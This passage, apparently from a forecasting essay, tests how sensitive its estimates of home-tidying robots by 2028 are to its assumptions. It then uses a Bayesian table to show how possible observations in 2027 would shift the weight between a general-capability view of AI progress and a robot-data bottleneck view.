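The forecasts depend most on how fast the robot's own inputs are assumed to improve. If they improve by 10 points a year instead of 3, which is possible given how quickly companies are collecting data, the bottleneck figure rises to 47% and the combined forecast to 56%. Starting from a success rate of 1% today instead of 10% lowers the combined forecast to 18%. If the time estimates can be wrong by a factor of three instead of two, the combined forecast barely changes, to 32%.

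New evidence changes the weights only if it is more likely under one view than under the other. The probabilities in the middle columns below are assumptions.

| Observation in 2027 | Chance under general-factor view | Chance under bottleneck view | New weight on general-factor view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better general model, with the same robot and robot data, raises tidying success from 10% to at least 50% | 60% | 5% | 89% |
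| Much more robot data, with the same general model, does the same | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| AI proves another Millennium problem | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| A company builds 1,000 humanoids a week | 50% | 50% | 40% |

For the first row, the new weight is (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05), or 89%. Swapping the general model would therefore shift the weights most. If success did not rise, the weight would fall to 22%, so the test would still be useful. Another famous proof would not change the weights, because both views expect mathematics to keep advancing.

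If more data raised success to 50% in the second experiment, that would be evidence against the general-factor view. It would also make a tidy home by 2028 more likely, because the missing data would have begun to arrive.
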